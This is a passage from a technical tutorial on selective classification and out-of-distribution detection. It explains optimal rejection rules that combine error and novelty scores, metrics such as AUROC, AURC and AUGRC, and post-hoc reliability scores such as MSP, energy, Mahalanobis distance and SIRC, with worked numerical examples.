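Chow's rule would accept the second input, because the classifier's confidence in its label is 98%. The mixed rule rejects it because inputs like it are much more common among novel inputs than among familiar ones. The third input is almost certainly familiar, but its label is too doubtful to accept.

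If rejecting any input, including a novel one, incurs a loss of c, b becomes q(m − c)/(1 − q), which is 0.089 in this example. The three decisions stay the same.

The decision on the second input does depend on how common novel inputs are. If they make up 1% of the traffic instead of 10%, b falls to 0.010 and the total to 0.071, so the system should accept the label. If the loss from accepting a novel input is also raised from 1 to 10, b rises to 0.101 and the system should again reject the label. A rare kind of novel input can therefore justify as many rejections as a common one if mislabeling it does enough harm.

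The rule also applies when a network cannot tell dogs from cats. Suppose that 1,000 pictures contain 300 airplanes, 300 cats, 300 trucks and 100 dogs, and that the dogs' features have the same distribution as the cats'. Any rule based on the features must then treat the 400 cats and dogs alike. Accepting them all incurs a total penalty of at least 100, since every dog gets a wrong label. Rejecting them all incurs a penalty of 0.2 for each of the 300 cats, or 60. The policy with the lowest penalty is therefore never to give the label "cat", even though the network recognizes cats well.

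### Three versions of the optimal rule

In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2023) derived a rule of this form from a slightly different problem. The user limits the share of all inputs that the system may reject, and says how bad it is to accept a novel input compared with mislabeling a familiar one. The best system within that limit compares a weighted sum of r(x) and g(x) with a threshold.

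The familiar rules are extreme cases of this one. If accepting novel inputs carries no penalty, the g(x) term disappears and Chow's rule remains. If only novelty matters, r(x) disappears, and the best rule rejects inputs with high g(x).

Narasimhan and colleagues also use this result to show how badly a threshold on confidence can fail. Consider two pictures that both get a confidence of 0.9 for "cat". If the first has a 95% chance of showing a known class, its label has an overall chance of 0.855 of being correct. If the second has a one in three chance of showing a known class, that overall chance is only 0.3. Any threshold on confidence accepts both pictures or rejects both.

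When the novel inputs all belong to one unseen class and the only aim is to detect it, the optimal rule can be to reject an input when the classifier's confidence is above a threshold, which is the reverse of normal practice. High confidence alone is not a reason to reject, because the threshold varies from input to input, depending on the label's overall chance of being right. A confidence far above that chance implies that the input probably belongs to the unseen class.

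Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, start from the familiar inputs instead. The user chooses the smallest share t of them that the system must accept, and a weight α between 0 and 1. The aim is then to minimize

(1 − α) × (selective risk on familiar inputs) + α × (share of novel inputs accepted)

They prove that the optimal score is

s(x) = r(x) + (α · t / (1 − α)) · g(x)

and that the system should accept inputs whose score falls below a threshold. The theorem holds for any classifier, including a poor one, as long as r(x) is that classifier's own chance of error. With α = 0.5 and t = 0.9, the weight on g(x) is 0.9.

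This weight does not depend on q, the share of novel inputs, because Franc and colleagues measure accepted novel inputs as a share of novel inputs, not of all traffic. They consider this an advantage, since q is usually unknown and often changes. But choosing a sensible α still requires at least a rough idea of q. A hospital that cares about the number of wrong diagnoses, for example, will be more concerned about novel scans if it receives a hundred a week than if it receives one.

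Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, remove the distinction between familiar and novel inputs altogether. They divide inputs only by whether the classifier labels them correctly. Let p_c(x) be the density of inputs with correct labels and p_w(x) the density of inputs with wrong ones, whether familiar, shifted or new. Their proposed score is the likelihood ratio

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x)

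The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, shows that accepting inputs only when this ratio is high enough lets through the fewest wrong labels of any rule that rejects the same share of correct labels. Any score that ranks inputs in the same order does equally well.

Ranking inputs by this ratio is the same as ranking them by their overall chance of a wrong label, because the odds that a label is right are the ratio multiplied by a constant. For the three inputs in the table above, that chance is 0.071, 0.370 and 0.308. With c = 0.2, Chow's rule applied to these figures accepts the first and rejects the other two, as before. The two approaches agree exactly if accepting a dog carries the same penalty as mislabeling a cat and every rejection carries a penalty of c.

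The likelihood ratio covers shifted inputs without a separate decision about whether they are OOD. A cartoon cat that the classifier labels correctly counts towards p_c, and one that it mislabels counts towards p_w. But the ratio gives every wrong label the same weight. If accepting a novel input is ten times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, rejecting inputs in order of the ratio alone no longer minimizes the total harm.

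Heng and Soh prove that confidence is an optimal score if, for every input, it equals the chance that the label is right. This is stricter than ordinary calibration. The calibrated network with a constant confidence of 0.9 meets the stricter condition only if every label has the same chance of being right. The condition also fails on a picture that clearly shows a dog, because the network's label has no chance of being right and softmax cannot give it a confidence of zero.

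### Estimating the density ratio

A developer can estimate r(x) from labeled familiar data but has no such data for g(x), because its numerator describes novel inputs that nobody has collected yet.

Franc and colleagues prove that no algorithm trained only on familiar data can guarantee a nearly optimal rejection rule for every possible distribution of novel inputs, however much familiar data it has. Suppose two hospitals have identical familiar scans but will encounter different new diseases. An algorithm trained only on the familiar scans gives both hospitals the same rule, even if the best rule for one rejects scans that the best rule for the other accepts.

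A detector can still work well on a particular problem, because the theorem only rules out a guarantee that holds without assumptions. For instance, if novel inputs were spread evenly over all possible inputs, g(x) would be proportional to 1/pᵢₙ(x), and familiar data would be enough to rank inputs by novelty. A detector that looks for unusual features relies on an assumption of this kind. The assumption works better for static or photographs of textures than for dogs, whose features in the network are similar to those of cats. Such a detector also gives a high score to the hairless cat, which is rare but familiar.

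Heng and Soh face the same difficulty in estimating p_w. Their method compares an input's features with those of training images that the classifier labels correctly and those that it mislabels, but a well-trained network mislabels few training images. The ResNet-34 in Guérin and colleagues' experiments misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, and by definition none of these belonged to a new class. Heng and Soh concentrate on covariate shift, where they report better results than existing scores. Mistakes on familiar images are more likely to be informative about covariate shift than about new classes.

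A plug-in estimator estimates r(x) and g(x) separately and inserts the estimates into the optimal rule. Narasimhan and colleagues propose two such estimators. The simpler one uses confidence to estimate r(x) and an existing novelty score to estimate g(x), so it needs no novel examples. They prove that the errors in the two estimates limit how far its loss can exceed the optimal rule's. This guarantee is weak if the novelty score is far from a true density ratio, and most such scores were not designed to be one.

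Their results on ImageNet reflect this. They measured the area under a curve of combined risk against the share of inputs rejected, where lower is better. With one novelty score, the plug-in rule did better than confidence alone on five of eight collections of novel images. It reduced the area from 0.241 to 0.145 on photographs of faces, but increased it from 0.325 to 0.378 on ImageNet-O, a collection of difficult novel images. With another novelty score, based on the size of the features, the plug-in rule did worse than confidence alone on all eight.

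A developer can get more information from unlabeled inputs recorded in use, which contain an unknown mixture of familiar and novel ones. Narasimhan and colleagues' second estimator and the method of Franc and colleagues both train a model to tell these inputs from the familiar training data, and then work out g(x) from its output. If the two samples are the same size and a share s of the recorded inputs is novel, the odds that an input x came from the recorded sample are

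odds(x) = (1 − s) + s · g(x)

and therefore

g(x) = (odds(x) − (1 − s)) / s

Dividing by s magnifies any error in the odds when novel inputs are rare. Suppose the true g(x) is 5. If half the recorded inputs are novel, the odds are 3, and overestimating them by 10% gives a g(x) of 5.6. If a tenth are novel, the odds are 1.4, and the same 10% error gives 6.4. The method also needs an estimate of s, which Franc and colleagues get by adding one parameter to an ordinary logistic regression.

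They tested the method with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table gives the area under the curve of their combined risk, in percent, against the share of familiar images accepted. Lower is better. SSB-Hard contains object categories similar to ImageNet's, and the iNaturalist images show plants from classes ImageNet lacks. The last row gives the best result from combining existing scores, which need no novel examples.

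| Share of recorded inputs that are novel | SSB-Hard | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.88 | 4.12 |
| 20% | 13.91 | 4.36 |
| 10% | 17.20 | 4.54 |
| Best combination of existing scores | 16.01 | 5.53 |

On the plants, the estimated ratio was useful even when only 10% of the recorded inputs were novel. On SSB-Hard, most of the benefit was gone when 20% were novel, and at 10% the method did slightly worse than the existing scores. Franc and colleagues picked the combination in the last row by its performance on the test data, so a developer could not count on choosing it in advance.

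Using both quantities helps a great deal when the estimate of g(x) is good. In a separate test on SSB-Hard, Franc and colleagues estimated the ratio from novel images with no familiar ones mixed in. The weighted sum reduced the area to 6.10, compared with 17.47 for confidence alone and 14.14 for the density ratio alone. The advantage of adding the two does not reliably carry over to commonly used scores. With some of these, SIRC, a heuristic that multiplies transformed scores, did better than the sum.

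In all these tests, the novel images used for training came from the same collections as those used for testing, but a deployed system may receive other kinds of novel input. Narasimhan and colleagues tested both cases with a network trained on CIFAR-100. When the recorded and test novel images came from the same collection, their second estimator had the best result of all the methods on five of seven collections, although only a tenth of the recorded inputs were novel. When the novel images came from different collections, it was best in only three of ten comparisons. The simpler estimator, which was built without any novel images, was best in the other seven.

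## Measuring whether a score separates right labels from wrong ones

A developer choosing between reliability scores can try each one on a labeled test set and check how well it ranks correct labels above wrong ones. Several measures summarize this, and the best score can depend on which measure the developer uses.

### Ten predictions in order

Suppose the airplane, cat and truck classifier labels ten test photographs, and we sort the labels by reliability score, highest first. The labels at ranks 4 and 9 are wrong, and the other eight are correct.

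For this task, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Eight correct labels and two wrong ones make 16 pairs. Three correct labels score higher than the error at rank 4, and seven score higher than the error at rank 9, so the AUROC is 10/16, or 0.625.

The false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95) is the share of wrong labels that pass at a single threshold, the highest one that at least 95% of the correct labels pass. Since 95% of eight is 7.6, all eight correct labels must pass here. The last of them is at rank 10, so both errors pass too and the FPR95 is 100%. The measure depends heavily on the few correct labels with the lowest scores, so swapping the labels at ranks 9 and 10 would lower it to 50%.

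In OOD detection, FPR95 usually means the share of novel inputs that a detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. The 66.5% that Li, Lu and colleagues reported for confidence uses this definition. Some papers treat the novel inputs as the positives instead, which gives a different number.

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage at every threshold. The last column of the table gives the risk for a perfect ranking, which puts the two errors at ranks 9 and 10.

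| Coverage | Accepted errors | Selective risk | Risk with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 16.7% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 14.3% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| 1.0 | 2 | 20% | 20% |

At 30% coverage the system makes no errors. At 50% coverage its risk is 20%, the same as when it accepts all ten labels.

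The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverage levels, and lower is better. Over the ten levels here it is 0.131. Excess AURC (e-AURC) is the AURC minus that of a perfect ranking, which is 0.031 here, so the e-AURC is 0.100.

### Accuracy mixed with ranking

AUROC doesn't measure how many labels are wrong. Suppose a change to the classifier makes the label at rank 10 wrong too. Accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, but the AUROC rises from 0.625 to 0.810, because the new error is easy to detect.

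Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) warn about this effect in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. Some methods for producing a reliability score also change how the classifier trains, so each method's score is tested on a different set of wrong labels. A method can therefore get a better AUROC by making the classifier worse. In the example, AURC correctly gets worse, rising from 0.131 to 0.141. Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure for this reason.

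AURC can mislead a developer who wants to know how well a score separates right labels from wrong ones. A classifier that is wrong on 2% of inputs and scores its labels at random has an AURC of 0.020. A classifier that is wrong on 20% of inputs but scores every wrong label below every right one has an AURC of 0.021. The first may be the better system, but its score is useless for deciding which inputs to reject.

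Excess AURC (e-AURC) is meant to remove the effect of accuracy but does so only partly. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 at any accuracy, but their e-AURC is 0.049 for a classifier with 5% errors and 0.179 for one with 20%. Shin and Kim (2026) use e-AURC as their primary measure in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* and describe it as comparable across networks of differing accuracy. The problem matters less for their main comparison because it tests a new score against plain confidence on the same networks. The new score matched or beat confidence in 382 of 385 tests by e-AURC and in 379 by AUROC.

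When two scores rank the labels of one fixed classifier, accuracy is the same for both, so it can't distort the comparison. If the classifiers also differ, the developer should report accuracy next to the ranking measure.

### The weight of a confident error

AURC has another problem, even when accuracy is held constant. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that selective risk is the wrong quantity to average over thresholds. Selective risk is the chance that an accepted label is wrong, which is the right figure for a patient whose diagnosis the system has already accepted. But its denominator, the number of accepted labels, shrinks as coverage falls, so a single high-confidence error has a large effect on the average.

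Traub and colleagues propose averaging the generalized risk instead, which is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of inputs, including rejected ones. In the example, this risk is zero up to 30% coverage, 10% from 40% to 80%, and 20% after that, so the average is 0.09. They call this average the area under the generalized risk coverage curve (AUGRC) and interpret it as the average risk of an undetected failure.

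The table shows how much one error among ten labels adds to each measure.

| Rank of the error | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.110 | 0.07 |
| 9 | 0.021 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

Moving an error up one rank always adds 0.01 to AUGRC. The same move adds 0.011 to AURC at the bottom of the list and 0.1 at the top.

This can reverse a comparison. Suppose one score puts the two errors at ranks 1 and 10, and another puts them at ranks 4 and 5. The first has the higher AUROC (0.5 against 0.375) and the better AUGRC (0.11 against 0.13), but its AURC is much worse (0.303 against 0.194).

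On a large test set, AUGRC depends only on the AUROC and the accuracy a:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ · (1 − a)²

The second term is what a perfect ranking would leave, and the first is the extra cost of misordered pairs. Raising either the AUROC or the accuracy while the other stays fixed always improves the result, which is not true of AURC. (With only ten labels the formula gives 0.08 instead of 0.09, because it treats the curve as continuous.)

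Traub and colleagues tested 13 scores on six datasets, and the new measure substantially changed the rankings on five of them. Three of the researchers, including Jaeger, had recommended AURC two years earlier. The changed rankings show that the choice of measure matters, but which ranking is right depends on how much a confident error should count.

AUGRC seems the better default for general comparisons, since few developers would deliberately choose AURC's weights. The case for AUGRC is weaker when a system will run at low coverage. If the system accepts only the top 30% of labels, the errors at ranks 4 and 5 do no harm, while an error at rank 1 makes a third of the accepted labels wrong. For a developer who already knows the coverage, the selective risk at that coverage matters more than any average over the curve.

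Both areas also work with graded losses, whereas AUROC needs every label to be either right or wrong. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) recommends measures that allow different losses, because plain accuracy often fails when some classes are rare. A missed tumor, for example, may deserve a larger loss than a false alarm. Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) are less suitable because they mix calibration with ranking and can't evaluate a score that isn't a probability, such as a distance between features.

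### Tests that leave out familiar errors

Papers on OOD detection usually report an AUROC for separating familiar inputs from novel ones, rather than right labels from wrong ones. The calculation is the same, but a familiar image that the classifier gets wrong counts as an input to accept.

Suppose we add two dogs to the ten photographs and the score ranks them 11th and 12th. The OOD-detection AUROC is 1.0, even though the errors at ranks 4 and 9 remain. A score that moved those two errors below the dogs would be ideal for withholding wrong labels, because every correct label would rank above every wrong one. But its OOD-detection AUROC would be 0.8, because two familiar images would rank below both dogs.

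Jaeger and colleagues object that many papers on OOD detection say they aim to catch a classifier's failures but test something else. They also argue, as Guérin and colleagues do, that the boundary between familiar and novel is partly a matter of opinion. For example, people could disagree about whether ape breeds absent from the training data are novel to a classifier for apes and bears.

They also point out that research on misclassification, like research on OOD detection, mostly left out shifted inputs from known classes. Such inputs, including blurred images, data from new hospitals and unfamiliar breeds, are common causes of error in practice.

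The study compared scores from all these fields, using the same classifiers wherever possible. It tested them on new classes, familiar classes with unseen subtypes, and 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, with images that included tissue slides and wildlife camera pictures. Plain softmax confidence performed best overall, though it still fails to flag some wrong labels, such as those given to the dogs among the cats. A score that beats confidence on one kind of novel input may therefore do worse across the range of failures that occur in a real system.

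When testing on new classes, Jaeger and colleagues remove the familiar images that the classifier gets wrong, so that the result reflects only the new classes. This makes sense for diagnosing one weakness. But a deployed system has no way to remove those images, so a developer who wants to know how the whole system will perform should keep them in the test.

### The share of novel inputs in the test

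A test on mixed traffic combines familiar inputs, including the ones the classifier gets wrong, with inputs from new classes. Every accepted input from a new class counts as an error, as in the rule from Li, Sha and colleagues. Inputs that look different but still show a known class, such as the cartoon cat, count as errors only if their labels are wrong. Li, Sha and colleagues have since extended such measures to systems with two scores.

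The result then depends on how many novel inputs the tester puts in. Let q be the novel share of the traffic, and suppose a fixed threshold accepts a share A of familiar inputs and a share N of novel ones. If W is the share of familiar inputs that the system both accepts and mislabels, then

selective risk = ((1 − q) · W + q · N) / ((1 − q) · A + q · N)

In the earlier example with 1,000 photographs and 200 dogs, A was 0.9, W was 0.01 and N was 0.75. With the same classifier and threshold, the selective risk is 1.9% if 1% of the inputs are novel, 9.5% if 10% are, and 46.1% if half are. A published selective risk on mixed traffic therefore means little unless the share of novel inputs is reported with it.

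The AUROC for familiar against novel inputs doesn't change with their proportions, since it compares one input from each group at a time. The AUROC for correct against wrong labels is a weighted average of two AUROCs, one comparing correct labels with errors on familiar inputs and the other comparing them with labels on novel inputs. The weights are each source's share of the wrong labels, so this average changes with the proportion of novel inputs.

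Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs. Score 1 has an AUROC of 0.90 against those errors but only 0.60 against novel inputs. Score 2 has AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.75, respectively.

| Novel share of the test | AUROC of score 1 | AUROC of score 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.61 | 0.75 |

Score 1 is the better choice if novel inputs are rare, and score 2 if they make up a tenth of the traffic. Many image benchmarks contain thousands of novel images because those images were easy to collect, and nobody expects the same proportion in use. Testing on a half-novel set would therefore favor score 2 even for a system that rarely receives novel inputs and should use score 1.

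Developers rarely know q in advance, but they can measure A, W and N separately and put several plausible values of q into the formula. They can do the same with the two AUROCs. If one score is better at every plausible value of q, the uncertainty about q doesn't affect the choice between scores, though it still affects the expected risk.

### The gap to a perfect ranking

A poor risk-coverage curve doesn't reveal its own cause. Rabanser and Papernot compare a system's accuracy on accepted inputs with the best accuracy that any ranking of the same labels could give. For a classifier with overall accuracy a, that limit at coverage c is

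1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a

The selective classification gap is the difference between the limit and the actual accuracy. In the example with ten labels, the limit at half coverage is 100% and the actual accuracy is 80%, so the gap is 20 percentage points. At full coverage the gap is zero, because all ten labels are accepted regardless of their ranking. The average gap over all coverage levels equals e-AURC.

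Their analysis attributes the gap to five sources.

| Source | Cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | The input doesn't determine the label, as in a picture too murky for anyone to identify | None for the given input, though repeated labeling can measure the noise |
| Approximation error | The network is too limited to find the best label | A larger or better pre-trained network |
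| Ranking error | The score places labels that are likely to be wrong above ones that are likely to be right | A better reliability score |
| Statistical noise | The test set is small | More test data, with four times as much halving the noise |
| Optimization and shift | Training stopped short of the best solution, or the inputs have changed | Better training, or adaptation to the new inputs |

Rabanser and Papernot prove an upper bound on the gap by adding these terms, which they acknowledge can interact. For example, a larger network may also rank its labels better. The printed definition of approximation error also has a flaw. If class 1 has a 40% chance on every input of a two-class problem and the network always predicts it, the formula gives an approximation error of zero, even though the network should have predicted the other class. The gap at 40% coverage is 0.6, but the terms for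 noise, approximation and ranking add up to only 0.4. The terms are therefore more useful as a list of causes to investigate than as quantities to add up.

In their tests with language models, the gap varied widely with the inputs. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters had an average gap of 0.107. The gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. The researchers sorted the questions by agreement between people and language models, so the noisiest quarter probably includes hard questions with clear answers as well as ambiguous ones. A 12-billion-parameter version had an average gap of 0.082.

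Temperature scaling improves calibration but hardly changes the ranking of predictions by confidence. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) gives the figures for three networks trained on CIFAR-100. The ensemble in the table averages the outputs of five separately trained networks.

| Network | Measure | Plain confidence | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
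| Small convolutional network | Average gap | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.065 |
| | ECE | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | Average gap | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| | ECE | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Average gap | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| | ECE | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.030 |

On the small network, temperature scaling removed nearly all of the calibration error and left the gap almost where it was. The reason is visible in the formula for confidence at temperature T:

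confidence = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp((zⱼ − z_max) / T))

The sum runs over every class except the predicted one. Raising T increases this sum, and so lowers confidence, for every input. Two inputs swap order in the confidence ranking only if their sums cross, which requires the scores of their runner-up classes to follow quite different patterns.

The ensemble reduced the gap because averaging several networks can change how the inputs rank by confidence. Averaging also changes the labels, so some of the ensemble's advantage may come from better accuracy, an effect e-AURC doesn't fully remove. Other calibration methods can make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives every confidence within a range the same value, so the scores can't be used to decide which of those labels to reject first.

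### The gap under shift

Rabanser and Papernot also measured the gap on inputs that had changed but still belonged to known classes. CIFAR-10-C applies corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. Camelyon17 is a cancer detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital than the training images. Accuracy on accepted inputs fell further below the limit as the corruptions became more severe, and the gap was also larger on images from the new hospital.

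The limit already allows for the lower overall accuracy, so a system with a perfect ranking would have shown no gap at any severity. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that rejection no longer isolates the easy inputs under shift. But the average gap of a random score also rises, from 0.049 to 0.179, when the error rate increases from 5% to 20%, so the growing gap alone is weaker evidence for this than it seems. An AUROC at each severity would show whether the ranking itself had deteriorated. Either way, a developer can't assume a threshold will give the same risk on corrupted images as on clean ones.

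### Errors in the test set

Every measure of OOD detection depends on the test inputs being correctly labeled as familiar or novel. OpenOOD, a 2022 benchmark, standardizes near and far OOD tests so that researchers can compare detectors on the same images. Developers often need a test closer to their own application, but such tests are easy to build incorrectly.

The document detector that scored an AUROC of 0.326 on memos is an example. Balachandran had chosen memos as the novel class because they resembled the other documents, but left them in the detector's reference set of familiar documents. An AUROC well below 0.5 is a useful warning of such a mistake because the score tends to put the two groups in the wrong order.

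Two changes each corrected the flawed test. Retraining the model without memos raised the AUROC to 0.911, and replacing the memos with advertisements, which the model had never seen, gave 0.936 without retraining. Retraining also improved two standard detectors, raising the Mahalanobis distance from 0.555 to 0.937 and a nearest-neighbor distance from 0.634 to 0.924. Neither had fallen below 0.5 in the flawed test, so a developer using only them could have mistaken the flaw for a hard problem.

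To catch such cases, Balachandran proposes comparing ordinary detectors with a linear classifier that has access to the supposedly novel examples. If that classifier separates the two groups almost perfectly while the best ordinary detector stays below 0.65, the "novel" class may have been part of training. The check flagged 18 of 20 test sets with a deliberate leak and one of 32 clean ones. All 52 test sets shared the same four networks, so they provide less evidence than 52 independent tests would. A developer who still has the training records can settle the question by looking for the class in them.

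The opposite mistake is to include images of objects from known classes in the novel set. Balachandran cites a 2023 study by Bitterwolf and colleagues that found this problem in more than half of the images in some widely used OOD test sets. If the classifier labels such an image correctly and the system accepts it, the test counts a right answer as a failure. Inspecting a sample of the accepted "novel" images by hand will expose this and takes little time, because those are the images that lower the score.

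## Scoring reliability from the trained network

A developer can calculate many reliability scores, called post-hoc scores, from a trained network's logits and features without changing its labels. These scores are easy to compare because they all rank the same right and wrong labels. Plain confidence (MSP) is the usual baseline. Researchers designed most of the alternatives to detect novel inputs, and many of these are worse than confidence at finding wrong labels.

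### Scores from the logits

Suppose the airplane, cat and truck network computes four features. The first three are the logits for airplane, cat and truck, and the classification layer ignores the fourth. The training images cluster around one center per class: (5, 0, 0, 0) for airplanes, (0, 5, 0, 0) for cats and (0, 0, 5, 0) for trucks. Within each class, the first three features have a variance of 1 and the fourth has a variance of 0.25. The network labels all three of these pictures "cat":

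| Picture | Features | Is the label right? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | (0, 4, 0, 0) | Yes |
| Murky truck | (0, 4, 3.5, 0) | No |
| Dog | (0, 4, 0, 3) | No |

MSP is the largest softmax probability:

s(x) = max pₖ

The classifier's confidence is high when one logit is much larger than the others. The clear cat gets 0.965 and the murky truck 0.615, so a threshold between the two would reject the truck. But the dog also gets 0.965, because it differs from the cat only in a feature that doesn't affect the logits.

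The maximum logit leaves out the softmax:

s(x) = max zₖ

Unlike MSP, this score falls when every logit falls by the same amount, which is useful if novel inputs produce weak logits for every class. Its weakness is that it leaves out competing classes, so all three pictures labeled "cat" score 4.

Energy adds up the evidence for every class:

s(x) = log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

(Some papers use the name for the negative of this quantity.) It is a smoothed version of the maximum logit, and it too tends to be low when all the logits are weak. The clear cat and the dog both score 4.04. The murky truck scores 4.49, the highest of the three, because its strong logit for "truck" adds to the sum. The connection with confidence is exact:

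log(MSP) = maximum logit − energy

A strong rival class raises the energy without changing the maximum logit, which lowers the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The label therefore looks more reliable by energy but less reliable by MSP.

### Scores from the features

A score based on the features can use information that the logits leave out. One such score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class center:

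M(x) = min over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here h is the image's feature vector, μ_c is the center of class c, and Σ is the covariance of the features within classes. A low value indicates a typical image. In the example, the distance is the sum of the squared differences from the center, each divided by that feature's variance. The clear cat's distance is 1 and the murky truck's is 1 + 12.25, or 13.25. The dog's is 1 + 9/0.25, or 37, because training images hardly vary in the fourth feature.

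The distance assumes that every class has the same simple shape and that unusual features mean a wrong label. It works well here because both assumptions hold, but neither has to hold in a real network. Shin and Kim tested 20 scores on ImageNet classifiers under 77 kinds of covariate shift: 15 corruptions at five strengths each, the hard natural photographs in ImageNet-A, and the drawings and other renditions in ImageNet-R. On ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.423 for separating right labels from wrong ones, which is worse than guessing, while MSP had 0.854.

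The failure depends heavily on the network and the kind of shift, so a developer can't assume that a result for the distance in one setting will hold in another. With the same network, the distance reached 0.800 on ObjectNet, another collection of photographs of everyday objects, though MSP did better with 0.822. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images with a WideResNet, the distance slightly beat MSP, 0.793 to 0.787.

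The nearest-neighbor distance makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It scales every feature vector to length one, then measures the distance from the image to its k-th nearest neighbor among the training images:

D(x) = ‖h/‖h‖ − h₍ₖ₎/‖h₍ₖ₎‖‖

An image has a small distance when many similar training images are nearby, whatever their classes. A murky picture may lie among murky training images of cats and trucks, so its distance is small even though its predicted label is little better than a random guess between the two.

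Trust Score compares the predicted class with its closest competitor:

T(x) = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class)

The distance to a class is the distance to its nearest training example, usually after unusual examples have been removed. With distances to class centers instead, the clear cat scores 6.40, the dog 2.24 and the murky truck 1.17. A low ratio means that another class fits almost as well. The score typically fails when a novel input resembles one known class much more than any other. If the dog's fourth feature were 1 instead of 3, its score would rise to 4.58, but its label would still be wrong.

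Trust Score also depends on how a particular network arranges its features. Shin and Kim found that on ImageNet-A with a ResNet-50, Trust Score had an AUROC of 0.420, compared with 0.554 for MSP. With ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, Trust Score outperformed MSP on the same photographs, with an AUROC of 0.734 compared with 0.698.

ViM combines energy with a residual. Training features vary mostly along a limited number of main directions, and the residual is the part of an image's feature vector that lies outside them. ViM subtracts its length from the energy:

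s(x) = energy − c · ‖residual‖

The constant c puts the two terms on a similar scale. If the first three features in the example are the main directions, the residual is 0 for the clear cat and the murky truck and 3 for the dog. With c = 1, the dog's score drops to 1.04. The murky truck's score stays at 4.49, still above the clear cat's, so ViM has the same problem with wrong labels as energy. ViM can also miss a novel input that differs from the training images only along the main directions.

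| Score | Clear cat | Murky truck | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.965 | 0.615 | 0.965 |
| Maximum logit | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Energy | 4.04 | 4.49 | 4.04 |
| Mahalanobis distance (lower is better) | 1 | 13.25 | 37 |
| Trust Score | 6.40 | 1.17 | 2.24 |
| ViM | 4.04 | 4.49 | 1.04 |

### Why a better novelty detector can miss more wrong labels

On these three pictures, ViM has an AUROC of 1 for OOD detection because it ranks both familiar pictures above the dog. Trust Score has an AUROC of only 0.5 because it ranks the murky truck below the dog. The results are reversed for withholding wrong labels. Trust Score gets 1 because it ranks the one correct label above both wrong ones, while ViM gets 0.5 because it ranks the mislabeled murky truck first.

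Xia and Bouganis, in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, found the same conflict in real networks. A score can improve at OOD detection by moving novel inputs further below the correctly labeled familiar ones, which also helps a system that withholds wrong labels. It can also improve by moving mislabeled familiar inputs up towards the correctly labeled ones, which groups the familiar inputs more tightly but makes wrong labels harder to find.

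One experiment used a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, with photographs of plants from iNaturalist as novel inputs. The energy score was better than maximum softmax probability (MSP) at separating familiar images from novel ones, but no better at separating correctly labeled images from novel ones. Its advantage came from giving higher scores to familiar images that the network had mislabeled. Energy was worse than MSP at separating right labels from wrong ones on familiar images, with an AUROC of 0.821 compared with 0.904.

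Xia and Bouganis attribute this to how networks learn. Ordinary training rewards good estimates of each class's probability, so on familiar inputs the largest softmax probability directly estimates the chance that the label is right. A score that departs from the softmax may gain information about novelty, but it loses some information about whether the label is right.

*Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification* (Xia and Bouganis, 2024), a later version of the study, added the nearest-neighbor distance. This distance had an AUROC of 0.981 for separating correctly labeled images from photographs of textures, compared with 0.929 for maximum softmax probability (MSP). Its AUROC for finding wrong labels on familiar images was only 0.686.

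The best choice therefore depends partly on how common novel inputs are. Xia and Bouganis varied their share and found that MSP did best when mistakes on familiar images made up most of the risk. Energy and ViM overtook it as novel inputs became more common, but only when those inputs, such as textures and medical scans, were very different from the training images. On novel inputs closer to the training classes, both did worse than MSP at every share tested.

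### SIRC

Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), the method that Xia and Bouganis propose, keeps confidence as the main score and uses a second score mostly to lower it. If S₁ is the confidence and S₂ is a feature-based score that tends to be lower on novel inputs, the combined score is

C = −(1 − S₁) · (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

The first factor, 1 − S₁, is the uncertainty in the softmax output. The second factor scales that uncertainty up when S₂ is unusually low. The constants a and b are computed only from familiar data. The constant a is the average of S₂ minus three standard deviations, and b is one divided by the standard deviation.

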